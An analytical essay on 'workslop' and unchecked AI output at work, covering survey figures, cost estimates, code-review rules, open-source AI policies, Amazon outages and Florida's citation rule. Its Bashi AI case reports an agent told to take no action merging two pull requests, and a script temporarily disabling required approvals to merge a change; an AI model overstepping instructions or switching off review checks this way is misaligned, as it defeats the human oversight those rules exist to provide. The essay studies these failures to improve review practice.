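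The 40 per cent figure is the share of workers who received workslop. UNLEASH's *40% of AI-generated content is 'workslop'* (2025) reported it as a share of AI output, which the survey did not measure. Respondents estimated that, on average, 15.4 per cent of the work they received was workslop, which is hard to reconcile with the 40 per cent figure. If the average includes the 60 per cent of workers who received none, workslop made up 38.5 per cent of what the rest received, which seems very high. If it covers only those who received some, the share across all workers was closer to 6 per cent.

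The admissions may be the stronger evidence, since senders know whether they used AI and have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness. Liebscher and colleagues found that sending workslop was more common among people who trusted AI highly, had little control over how they used it, worked for organisations that encouraged it, or felt unsafe speaking openly at work. The link with trust is evidence against the hopeful view of trust calibration, that people check less only where the tool has proved reliable. However, these are associations from a single survey, and people who send poor work may have come to trust AI for many reasons.

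Workslop mostly passed between colleagues of equal rank, but some went up to managers and some came down from them. Recipients lower in the hierarchy have less freedom to send it back, whereas a code reviewer can decline to approve a change. MacLellan quotes a project manager who felt too uncomfortable to ask her supervisor to redo poor work, so she redid it herself.

Sending workslop also damages the sender's reputation. About half of recipients thought the sender less creative, capable and reliable, and 42 per cent thought the sender less trustworthy. This should encourage people to check their work, but only if they hear about it. Otherwise, they may conclude that the work they didn't check was good enough. The Decoder reports that 34 per cent of respondents told teammates or supervisors about such incidents.

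### How BetterUp reached $9 million

BetterUp estimates that workslop costs a company with 10,000 employees "over $9 million" a year. If 40 per cent of employees are affected, at $186 a month each, the annual total is $8.93 million, so BetterUp probably used less rounded figures. ITPro's *Why AI 'workslop' is bad for employees and costs businesses millions* gives the share affected as 41 per cent, which brings the total to $9.15 million.

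The size of the company is an assumption, and everything else depends on what respondents believed or remembered:

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Workers affected | 40 or 41% | Recipients' belief that a colleague had sent them poor AI-generated work |
| Time lost | About 3.4 hours a month | Recipients' memory of the past month |
| Value of that time | $186 a month | Time lost, priced at respondents' self-reported salaries |
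| Company size | 10,000 | Chosen as an example |

BetterUp describes the $186 in one place as the monthly cost per employee and in another as the monthly cost of each incident per affected employee. The $9 million total is only possible if the cost applies to affected employees alone, because it would be $22.3 million if every employee lost $186 a month. The $186 also can't be the cost of a single incident lasting under two hours, unless desk workers earn about $100 an hour. Dividing it by the 3.4 hours a month that Liebscher and colleagues report gives a more believable rate of about $55 an hour. Those 3.4 hours imply nearly two incidents a month.

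A larger problem is that the estimate counts the recipient's time but not the time the sender saved. BetterUp says dealing with workslop took about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work. Suppose a sender would have spent 91 minutes writing a proper report, but instead spends five minutes getting one from a chatbot, and a colleague then spends 111 minutes sorting it out. The company has used 116 minutes of staff time instead of 91, a loss of 25 minutes. If every incident were like this one, and both people earned the same, the annual loss would be about $2 million.

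The sender in this example still saves 86 minutes, which is an incentive to do it again. The company's loss grows quickly with the number of readers. If three colleagues each spend 111 minutes on the report, the company's net loss is more than four hours. BetterUp calls its estimate a minimum because it leaves out staff turnover and damaged trust, but counting the sender's saved time would lower the estimate, and nobody has measured either well enough to say which is larger. Even at face value, 3.4 hours a month for 38 per cent of workers is less than 1 per cent of a full-time workforce's hours.

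### What recipients cannot know

The survey's main question, which Collins (2025) reproduces in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, was about work that "you believe is AI-generated" and that looked complete but was unhelpful, low quality, or seemed to show too little effort by the sender. Respondents had to guess whether AI wrote the document and how hard the sender tried.

Such guesses could lead the survey to overstate or understate how much bad AI work is passed around. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) acknowledges that human writing can read as slop too, so a colleague may have written a clumsy memo full of stock phrases without AI. A recipient may also accept a smooth AI-generated report without noticing a wrong figure, and so never count it.

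Collins mainly objects that the researchers had no baseline. He has received plenty of poor human work and thinks he would easily have spent more than two hours a month fixing it. People who send poor AI work might have sent poor work anyway, and the AI version may even be better. The researchers also asked about bad AI work but not about good AI work or time saved. In a later BetterUp survey, 84 per cent of leaders said AI saved them time, an average of 6.5 hours a week. That figure is no more reliable than the others, but it is far larger than 3.4 hours a month.

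He also noticed that about 10 per cent of respondents said they saw the sender as more capable or trustworthy after receiving workslop. Some of them probably answered without reading the question.

These objections defeat the claim in the title of the researchers' *Harvard Business Review* article that workslop is "destroying productivity", because showing a loss requires a comparison and the survey made none. They only partly weaken the finding about who does the checking. A recipient who spends two hours repairing a report is doing work the sender could have done, whether or not people also did this in 2019. But without a baseline, the survey cannot show that more of this work now falls on recipients.

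BetterUp also has a commercial interest in these findings. In its account of the costs, it says that trust within a team "reduces workslop by 61%" and that employers can develop such trust, then ends by offering its own platform. One round of survey answers cannot show that trust reduces workslop, because trusting teams may also have lighter workloads or better managers. The Stanford researchers' involvement makes the basic percentages more credible, but it does not establish that building trust would reduce workslop.

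### Workers who admit not checking

*AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) describes a University of Melbourne survey that asked 32,352 workers in 47 countries about their own habits. Of those who used AI at work, 66 per cent said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Sixty-one per cent had avoided revealing that they used AI, and 55 per cent had presented AI-generated material as their own. A research partnership between the university and the consultancy KPMG Australia helped fund the researchers.

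The 66 per cent is the most direct figure on unchecked office work, but it counts everyone who has ever used AI output without checking it. Someone who once accepted a suggested email greeting unread counts the same as someone who forwards unread reports every day. The figure could therefore be high even if workers checked nearly all the AI output they used.

Concealing AI use causes a separate problem, because a reader who does not know that AI wrote a report cannot decide to read it more carefully. But people who hide their use of AI may still check the work. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 short interviews about AI at work, conducted by an Anthropic AI system. Where effort came up, 82.4 per cent of workers hid how little the work had taken or let others assume it had taken more, and only 5.5 per cent resisted. They cared more about being able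 to stand behind the work. Cases of workers protecting that ability, for example by checking sources or refusing to sign something they had not finalised, outnumbered cases of giving it up by 1.39 to 1.

Among scientists the ratio was nine to one. One scientist said that the AI made up quotations about half the time, and that experts would be reviewing the application. Among creative professionals the ratio was one to two. This suggests that people check AI output when they expect a knowledgeable reader to catch mistakes. If so, unchecked work would be most common where nobody who receives it can judge it. The evidence is weak, however, because a language model classified the interviews, and human coders agreed with it least about which ones concerned taking responsibility for the work.

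Unchecked output can also leave the organisation. According to Lockey and Gillespie, Deloitte Australia apologised in October 2025 for an A$440,000 report to the federal government that contained multiple AI-generated errors. Deloitte had a fee and a reputation to protect, and a client that might well read the report closely, but the errors still got past it. No one knows how often this happens, because such reports, like bad court filings, attract attention only when someone finds the mistakes.

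### Whether the recipient does the checking

If senders leave the checking to the recipient, it still gets done only if the recipient agrees to do it. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft staff what they considered good and bad practice when a coworker uses AI on work that reaches them. Of the roughly 990 people whose answers they analysed, 63.6 per cent said that the sender should read and verify the work before sending it. The question was open-ended, so others may have agreed without mentioning it. Some of the same people were among the 18.9 per cent who complained of senders who left the checking or editing to them.

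Fourteen respondents objected to AI-generated documents marked "please verify", which one described as subcontracting the work to the reader. Others objected when a colleague who was supposed to review their code only ran it through an AI reviewer, which they could have done themselves. One respondent's coworker used AI to summarise a document the respondent had written, then asked the respondent whether the summary was correct.

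These answers describe what people at one technology company think others owe them, not necessarily how they behave themselves. One respondent said that everyone at work puts their writing through AI and added, "I do too, because they tell me to". Southern (2026) reports in *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* that Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, has complained about unreviewed AI output being passed to coworkers. Southern also cites freelance marketplace data showing growing demand for people to clean up AI's work, so some firms now pay outsiders for checks that their own staff skipped.

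Some recipients refuse to read unchecked AI output. One of the Microsoft staff asked, "If they didn't take the time to read it, why should I?" In August 2026, an X user posted "AI;DR" ("AI; didn't read") and received more than 16,000 likes, according to *The fight against AI workslop* (Kitson, 2026). The post's popularity shows little about what people do at work. But if a recipient ignores a report that the sender didn't read either, nobody has checked it, which is harmless only if nobody uses it.

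It is worse when the recipient trusts the report and builds on it. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* describes an argument that low-quality AI output accumulates in a company's records and degrades the information that later work relies on. Suppose an AI-written market summary overstates a competitor's sales. An analyst copies the number into a forecast, and a manager cites the forecast in a budget. The number now looks more reliable because two employees have used it, although nobody has checked it.

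### Surveys from 2026

Researchers can only show whether people are passing on more unchecked work by asking similar people the same question more than once. BetterUp and Stanford come closest to doing this. They surveyed nearly 2,300 workers in the United States, Canada and Britain between September 2025 and March 2026, according to BetterUp's *Workslop*. Among Canadian desk workers, 44 per cent had received workslop in the past month and 55 per cent had sent some. Both figures are slightly higher than the American ones from 2025, but the gap could as easily reflect a difference between countries as a change over time.

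Zety, which offers résumé advice, found that more than half of 1,000 US workers had received workslop from a manager. The figure in BetterUp's 2025 survey was only 16 per cent, though accounts are unclear on whether that is a share of workers or of workslop. Zety's definition also includes AI work that lacks proper review, and BetterUp asked only about the past month, so the difference is not evidence that workslop from managers has surged.

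In January 2026 the software company Zapier reported that, in a survey of more than 1,100 US business users of AI, 58 per cent spent at least three hours a week revising or redoing AI output, according to Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026). Some of those hours may be the checking that coworkers want senders to do, though Tech Newsday presents them as a hidden drawback of AI. In the same survey, 92 per cent said AI made them more productive.

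In July 2026, the research group Epoch AI studied how much work people delegate to AI, using a sample that offers a better starting point for measuring a trend. Its 1,106 employed US adults came from a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits by sampling home addresses, which reduces the bias from people choosing to take part. Asking such a panel every year how much AI output they had passed on unread would show how the amount changes, though people who hide their AI use from colleagues may not be frank with a pollster either.

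## Rules that require a person to check, and whether they work

Many employers, software projects and courts have tightened their rules on checking AI-generated work since 2025, as one would expect if institutions learn from cases where people failed to check. Some companies, such as Vercel and Intercom, have relaxed theirs. The new rules have produced more approvals, but there is little evidence that they have made people examine the work more closely.

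### How a project blocks a merge

Administrators of a GitHub project can protect the official copy of the code so that changes to it require approval, passing tests, or both. They can also require approval from the people responsible for each part of the code, who are listed in a "code owners" file. Another setting cancels an approval if the code changes afterwards, which stops an author from getting a harmless version approved and then merging a different one.

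These rules count approvals by account, and an account's approval need not represent a person's judgement. According to *Who Approved This?*, GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, has been able to submit approvals that count towards the required number since September 2026. Maintainers who want a human decision therefore have to list only people as code owners and prevent agents from using those people's accounts. GitHub is stricter about changes that its Copilot agent writes. It does not count approval from the person who requested the change, in effect treating that person as an author.

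### A startup before and after enforcement

*Who Approved This?* covers 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026 at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. The paper's author is the company's technical lead, who ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. Two engineers reviewed pull requests and also wrote code with agents. The company tightened its review rule because prospective clients wanted to know how it protected their documents and because it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit (an outside examination of a company's controls over customer data), not because of a failure.

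The rule required a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. Until 27 September administrators could ignore it, and they usually did. For the next five days the team worked under the rule but switched it off for some merges. From 3 October it stayed on. Leaving out routine updates by a bot, the merges divide as follows:

| Period | Merges | Approved by another account first | Approved and tested in their final version |
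|---|---|---|---|
| To 27 September | 391 | 127 (32%) | 103 (26%) |
| 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 (69%) | 41 (69%) |
| 3 to 16 October | 273 | 273 (100%) | 267 (98%) |

The six exceptions in the last period went into working branches, which the rule did not cover. All 263 merges into the official copy followed the rule.

Written instructions had been much less reliable. In August, the lead told an agent to research a question and take no action, but it merged two pull requests. Agents could also change the rule, because they worked through the lead's account, which had administrator rights. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later.

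Reviewers requested changes on 5.2 per cent of pull requests after 27 September (18 of 344), compared with 2.7 per cent before (12 of 442). This is the study's only before-and-after sign that reviewers did more than approve, and the counts are small enough that the difference could be chance. The share of merges approved by another account roughly tripled, while the share with requested changes did not quite double, so the additional reviews led to objections only about half as often as the earlier ones. Reviewers may previously have chosen to review the pull requests that worried them, or they may have reviewed less carefully once they had to approve everything. The study covers only merged pull requests, so it would miss a review that stopped a change altogether.

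### What the approvals stood for

For 71 of the 263 merges into the official copy, the only valid approval came from an agent using the lead's account. In 57 of these, the change also showed signs that an agent had helped write it. The agent in charge of approvals first reviewed the code itself, then often ran a script that submitted an approval if the tests had passed. The lead made some of these approval decisions and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which were which. The 71 merges therefore can't all be counted as lacking a human decision, but GitHub's record cannot show that a person decided on any of them.

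Engineers' accounts approved the other 192, but agents did some of that reviewing. One engineer told the lead, "I answer agent work with agent review". Review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the comments, and the engineer checked their findings against real data and decided what to post. When asked whether they read and understood every changed line, this engineer answered three on a five-point scale and the other engineer answered four. Checking an agent's findings is real review, but it will not reveal a problem the agent missed.

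Even a detailed written review is weak evidence that the reviewer read the code closely. On 14 October, one engineer approved eight linked pull requests within ten minutes, writing 459 to 870 characters of comment on each. Together the pull requests changed 1,325 lines in 56 files. The engineer may have studied the code beforehand, or agents may have drafted the comments.

Review can also find a problem without stopping the merge. Just after the study's cutoff, an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on condition that the team fix a figure that would otherwise be taken as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both without the fixes. The engineer later submitted one of the fixes separately. The study recommends that reviewers put such conditions in a request for changes, because the rule counts an approval regardless of any conditions written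 in it.

Both engineers said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code in front of them. One engineer ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automatic system had passed it. These are two engineers at one company answering their own manager's questions, so their accounts can't show how common this is. They do suggest that a rule meant to make people examine the work would have to require this kind of outside test.

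### AI policies in open-source projects

Public projects also receive code from strangers, whose employers and working habits they cannot control. Many have responded by publishing rules for contributors who use AI. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found such policies in 245 of GitHub's 2,000 most popular projects, or about 12 per cent. They added 36 from other well-known projects and organisations and classified all 281:

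| What the policy says | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code contributions | 83.3% |
| Forbids it | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| Makes the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |

Most of these rules are new. Of 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, drawn from a larger set of projects, 84 date from 2026, and maintainers have already revised about half of the 92. Using data from 2025, Gao and colleagues found guidelines on AI agents in only 19 of 145 projects. They had picked those projects because their documents contained words such as "agent", so the share among all projects was probably lower.

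"Human involvement" in these policies usually means that contributors must understand, test and be able to explain what they submit. This makes the contributor the first reviewer, but a project cannot directly confirm that the contributor did these checks. Some projects look for indirect signs. Vitest, a testing tool, labels a pull request "maybe automated" if it seems to involve no human, and closes it after three days unless a real person responds. The most common countermeasure against poor AI contributions is to close them with little or no review. Hora and colleagues found this in 91 policies, and threats to ban or block users in 39.

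The best evidence that such policies change behaviour comes from a 2026 study by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich. As Rahman and colleagues summarise it, projects that adopted a policy had more disclosure of AI use and richer discussion during review. They also mention differences in code quality, but do not say whether it was better or worse. These correlations do not prove that the policies caused the differences. Maintainers who write a policy may already be more attentive, and some of the extra discussion may be questions about whether contributors used AI.

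Many contributors of bad AI code do not disclose that they used AI. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examined 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had labelled as slop and found that about 14 per cent disclosed AI use. This figure does not measure compliance with disclosure rules, because the sample was not limited to projects that had them. Contributors have a reason to hide AI use if they expect maintainers to close anything marked as AI-written. The JavaScript project Deno tries to counter this by promising not to penalise AI use and by rejecting pull requests when it suspects that AI use was hidden.

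Disclosure improves checking only if reviewers act on it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 61.1 per cent of 239 practitioners said they required more evidence before approving AI-written changes than human-written ones. The experiments it cites are less consistent. In one with 28 students, knowing that AI had written the code led people to put more effort into some kinds of checking. In another, 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as written by a person or by AI. The label had no clear effect, but more complex code made them more likely to accept a wrong revision.

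Projects can also protect review by accepting less work. Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, found that AI policies aim partly to protect maintainers' limited attention. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, found that pull requests to 294 widely used projects rose after 2025 while the share that was merged fell, most sharply for one-time contributors. In January 2026 the cURL project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying people for reporting security flaws. By July 2025, only about 5 per cent of reports had been valid. Such restrictions give reviewers more time for each contribution, but they also turn away newcomers who might have become reviewers.

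### Extra sign-off after outages at Amazon

Employers can add approvals after something goes wrong, but it may be unclear whether AI was to blame. In March 2026 more than 22,000 people reported problems with Amazon's shopping site and app. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that a senior vice-president, Dave Treadwell, planned to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied that it required this. It said in a statement that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that outage, an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. But according to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times had seen two versions of an internal document, and only the earlier one listed AI-assisted changes as a factor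 in a pattern of incidents.

NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems. Engineers had to document each change to these systems and get two reviews before releasing it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes the reset as temporary "controlled friction" while the company worked on longer-term safeguards. The reset is compatible with Amazon's denial because it applied to particular systems, while the denial concerned engineers who use AI tools.

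The episode is some evidence that institutions tighten their rules after visible failures. It also shows a limit of extra sign-off. If Amazon's account is right, a second reviewer would probably have had to know the wiki was out of date to catch the mistake.

### From disclosure orders to Florida's rule

Judges have mostly responded to fabricated citations by fining individual lawyers, removing them from cases or referring them to professional disciplinary bodies. Some courts have also issued standing orders, which apply to everyone who files there. Several Florida judicial circuits ordered people to disclose any use of AI in court documents and to certify that the contents were accurate.

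The Supreme Court of Florida (2026) replaced these local orders with one statewide rule, effective 15 June 2026, in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*. Anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". If that is untrue, a court can impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer notice and a chance to respond. The Supreme Court called the local orders reasonable but said they had created a patchwork of duties. It barred lower courts from imposing their own requirements on AI disclosure or accuracy.

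Florida has moved away from disclosure just as many software projects are adopting it. Judges can use disclosures to identify filings that may need a closer look, if signers are honest. Florida's rule applies equally to a case invented by a chatbot and a wrong page number typed by hand, so a court does not have to establish whether anyone used AI.

The wording is also strict. Signers vouch for the general merits of a filing only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief", but the new line about citations has no such qualification, so a lawyer who honestly trusted a colleague's research could still breach it. However, the rule does not specify how to verify a citation. Signers must have read the document they file, but not the cases it cites, so a lawyer who looks up nothing complies with the new requirement if the citations all happen to be genuine and accurate.

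### Whether penalties deter

The levelling off in known cases during 2026 cannot show whether sanctions, standing orders or Florida's rule have reduced fabricated citations, because AI tools, lawyers' habits and penalties were all changing at once. A successful rule could raise the number of known cases at first, by giving opponents and judges more reason to look for errors.

Some Florida circuits adopted local orders before June 2026 and others did not. Researchers could audit random filings from both groups, from before and after the orders. If fabrications fell more in the circuits with orders, that would be fairly good evidence that the orders worked.

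Deterrence also depends on how likely a lawyer is to be caught. Suppose that checking the citations in a brief takes an hour worth $300, that 5 per cent of AI drafts contain a fabrication, and that courts notice 40 per cent of those filed. A $5,000 fine then costs a lawyer who never checks an average of $100 per brief, less than the $300 check. If lost clients and a damaged reputation bring the full cost of being caught to $50,000, the average rises to $1,000 and checking pays. If better tools then cut the share of drafts with a fabrication to 1 per cent, the average falls to $200, and a lawyer who cares only about the money would stop checking. A penalty large enough to make lawyers check an unreliable tool's work can therefore be too small once the tool improves, even though each fabrication harms the client as much as before.

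Actual penalties are often mild, and most of the US entries involving a lawyer in Vaquill's count record no professional sanction.

### Blocking a change and punishing a signer

A software project can stop a change before it affects anyone, whereas a court usually acts after a false citation has already wasted an opponent's or a judge's time. The software rule also works whether or not the author fears being caught. At Bashi AI, the rule was routinely ignored at first, but within weeks it covered every merge into the official copy.

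Software projects check whether someone followed a review procedure, while courts check the result. GitHub can confirm that an approval exists but not that the approver read the code. A court can hold the lawyer who signed a filing responsible for an invented case in it, but a project could not fairly punish a reviewer for every missed bug.

Courts could check citations automatically when a document arrives, much as software projects run compulsory tests. But the AI checkers that Liu and colleagues tested also flagged some genuine citations, so if a court rejected every flagged filing, some lawyers with accurate briefs would miss their deadlines. It would be safer to warn the lawyer and allow a day to respond, though this would still do little about briefs that misdescribe real cases.

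Software projects could ask reviewers for more than an approval. *Who Approved This?* proposes giving agents their own accounts, so that only people can provide the approvals that count, and having each team state what an approval means. Separate accounts would ensure that a person makes the final click, but not that the person pays attention, since most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment personally approved a dangerous command. A project could also require the reviewer to report a test of the change against real data, the kind of check that Bashi AI's engineers found useful. An agent could write that report too, but another person could repeat the test to check the result.
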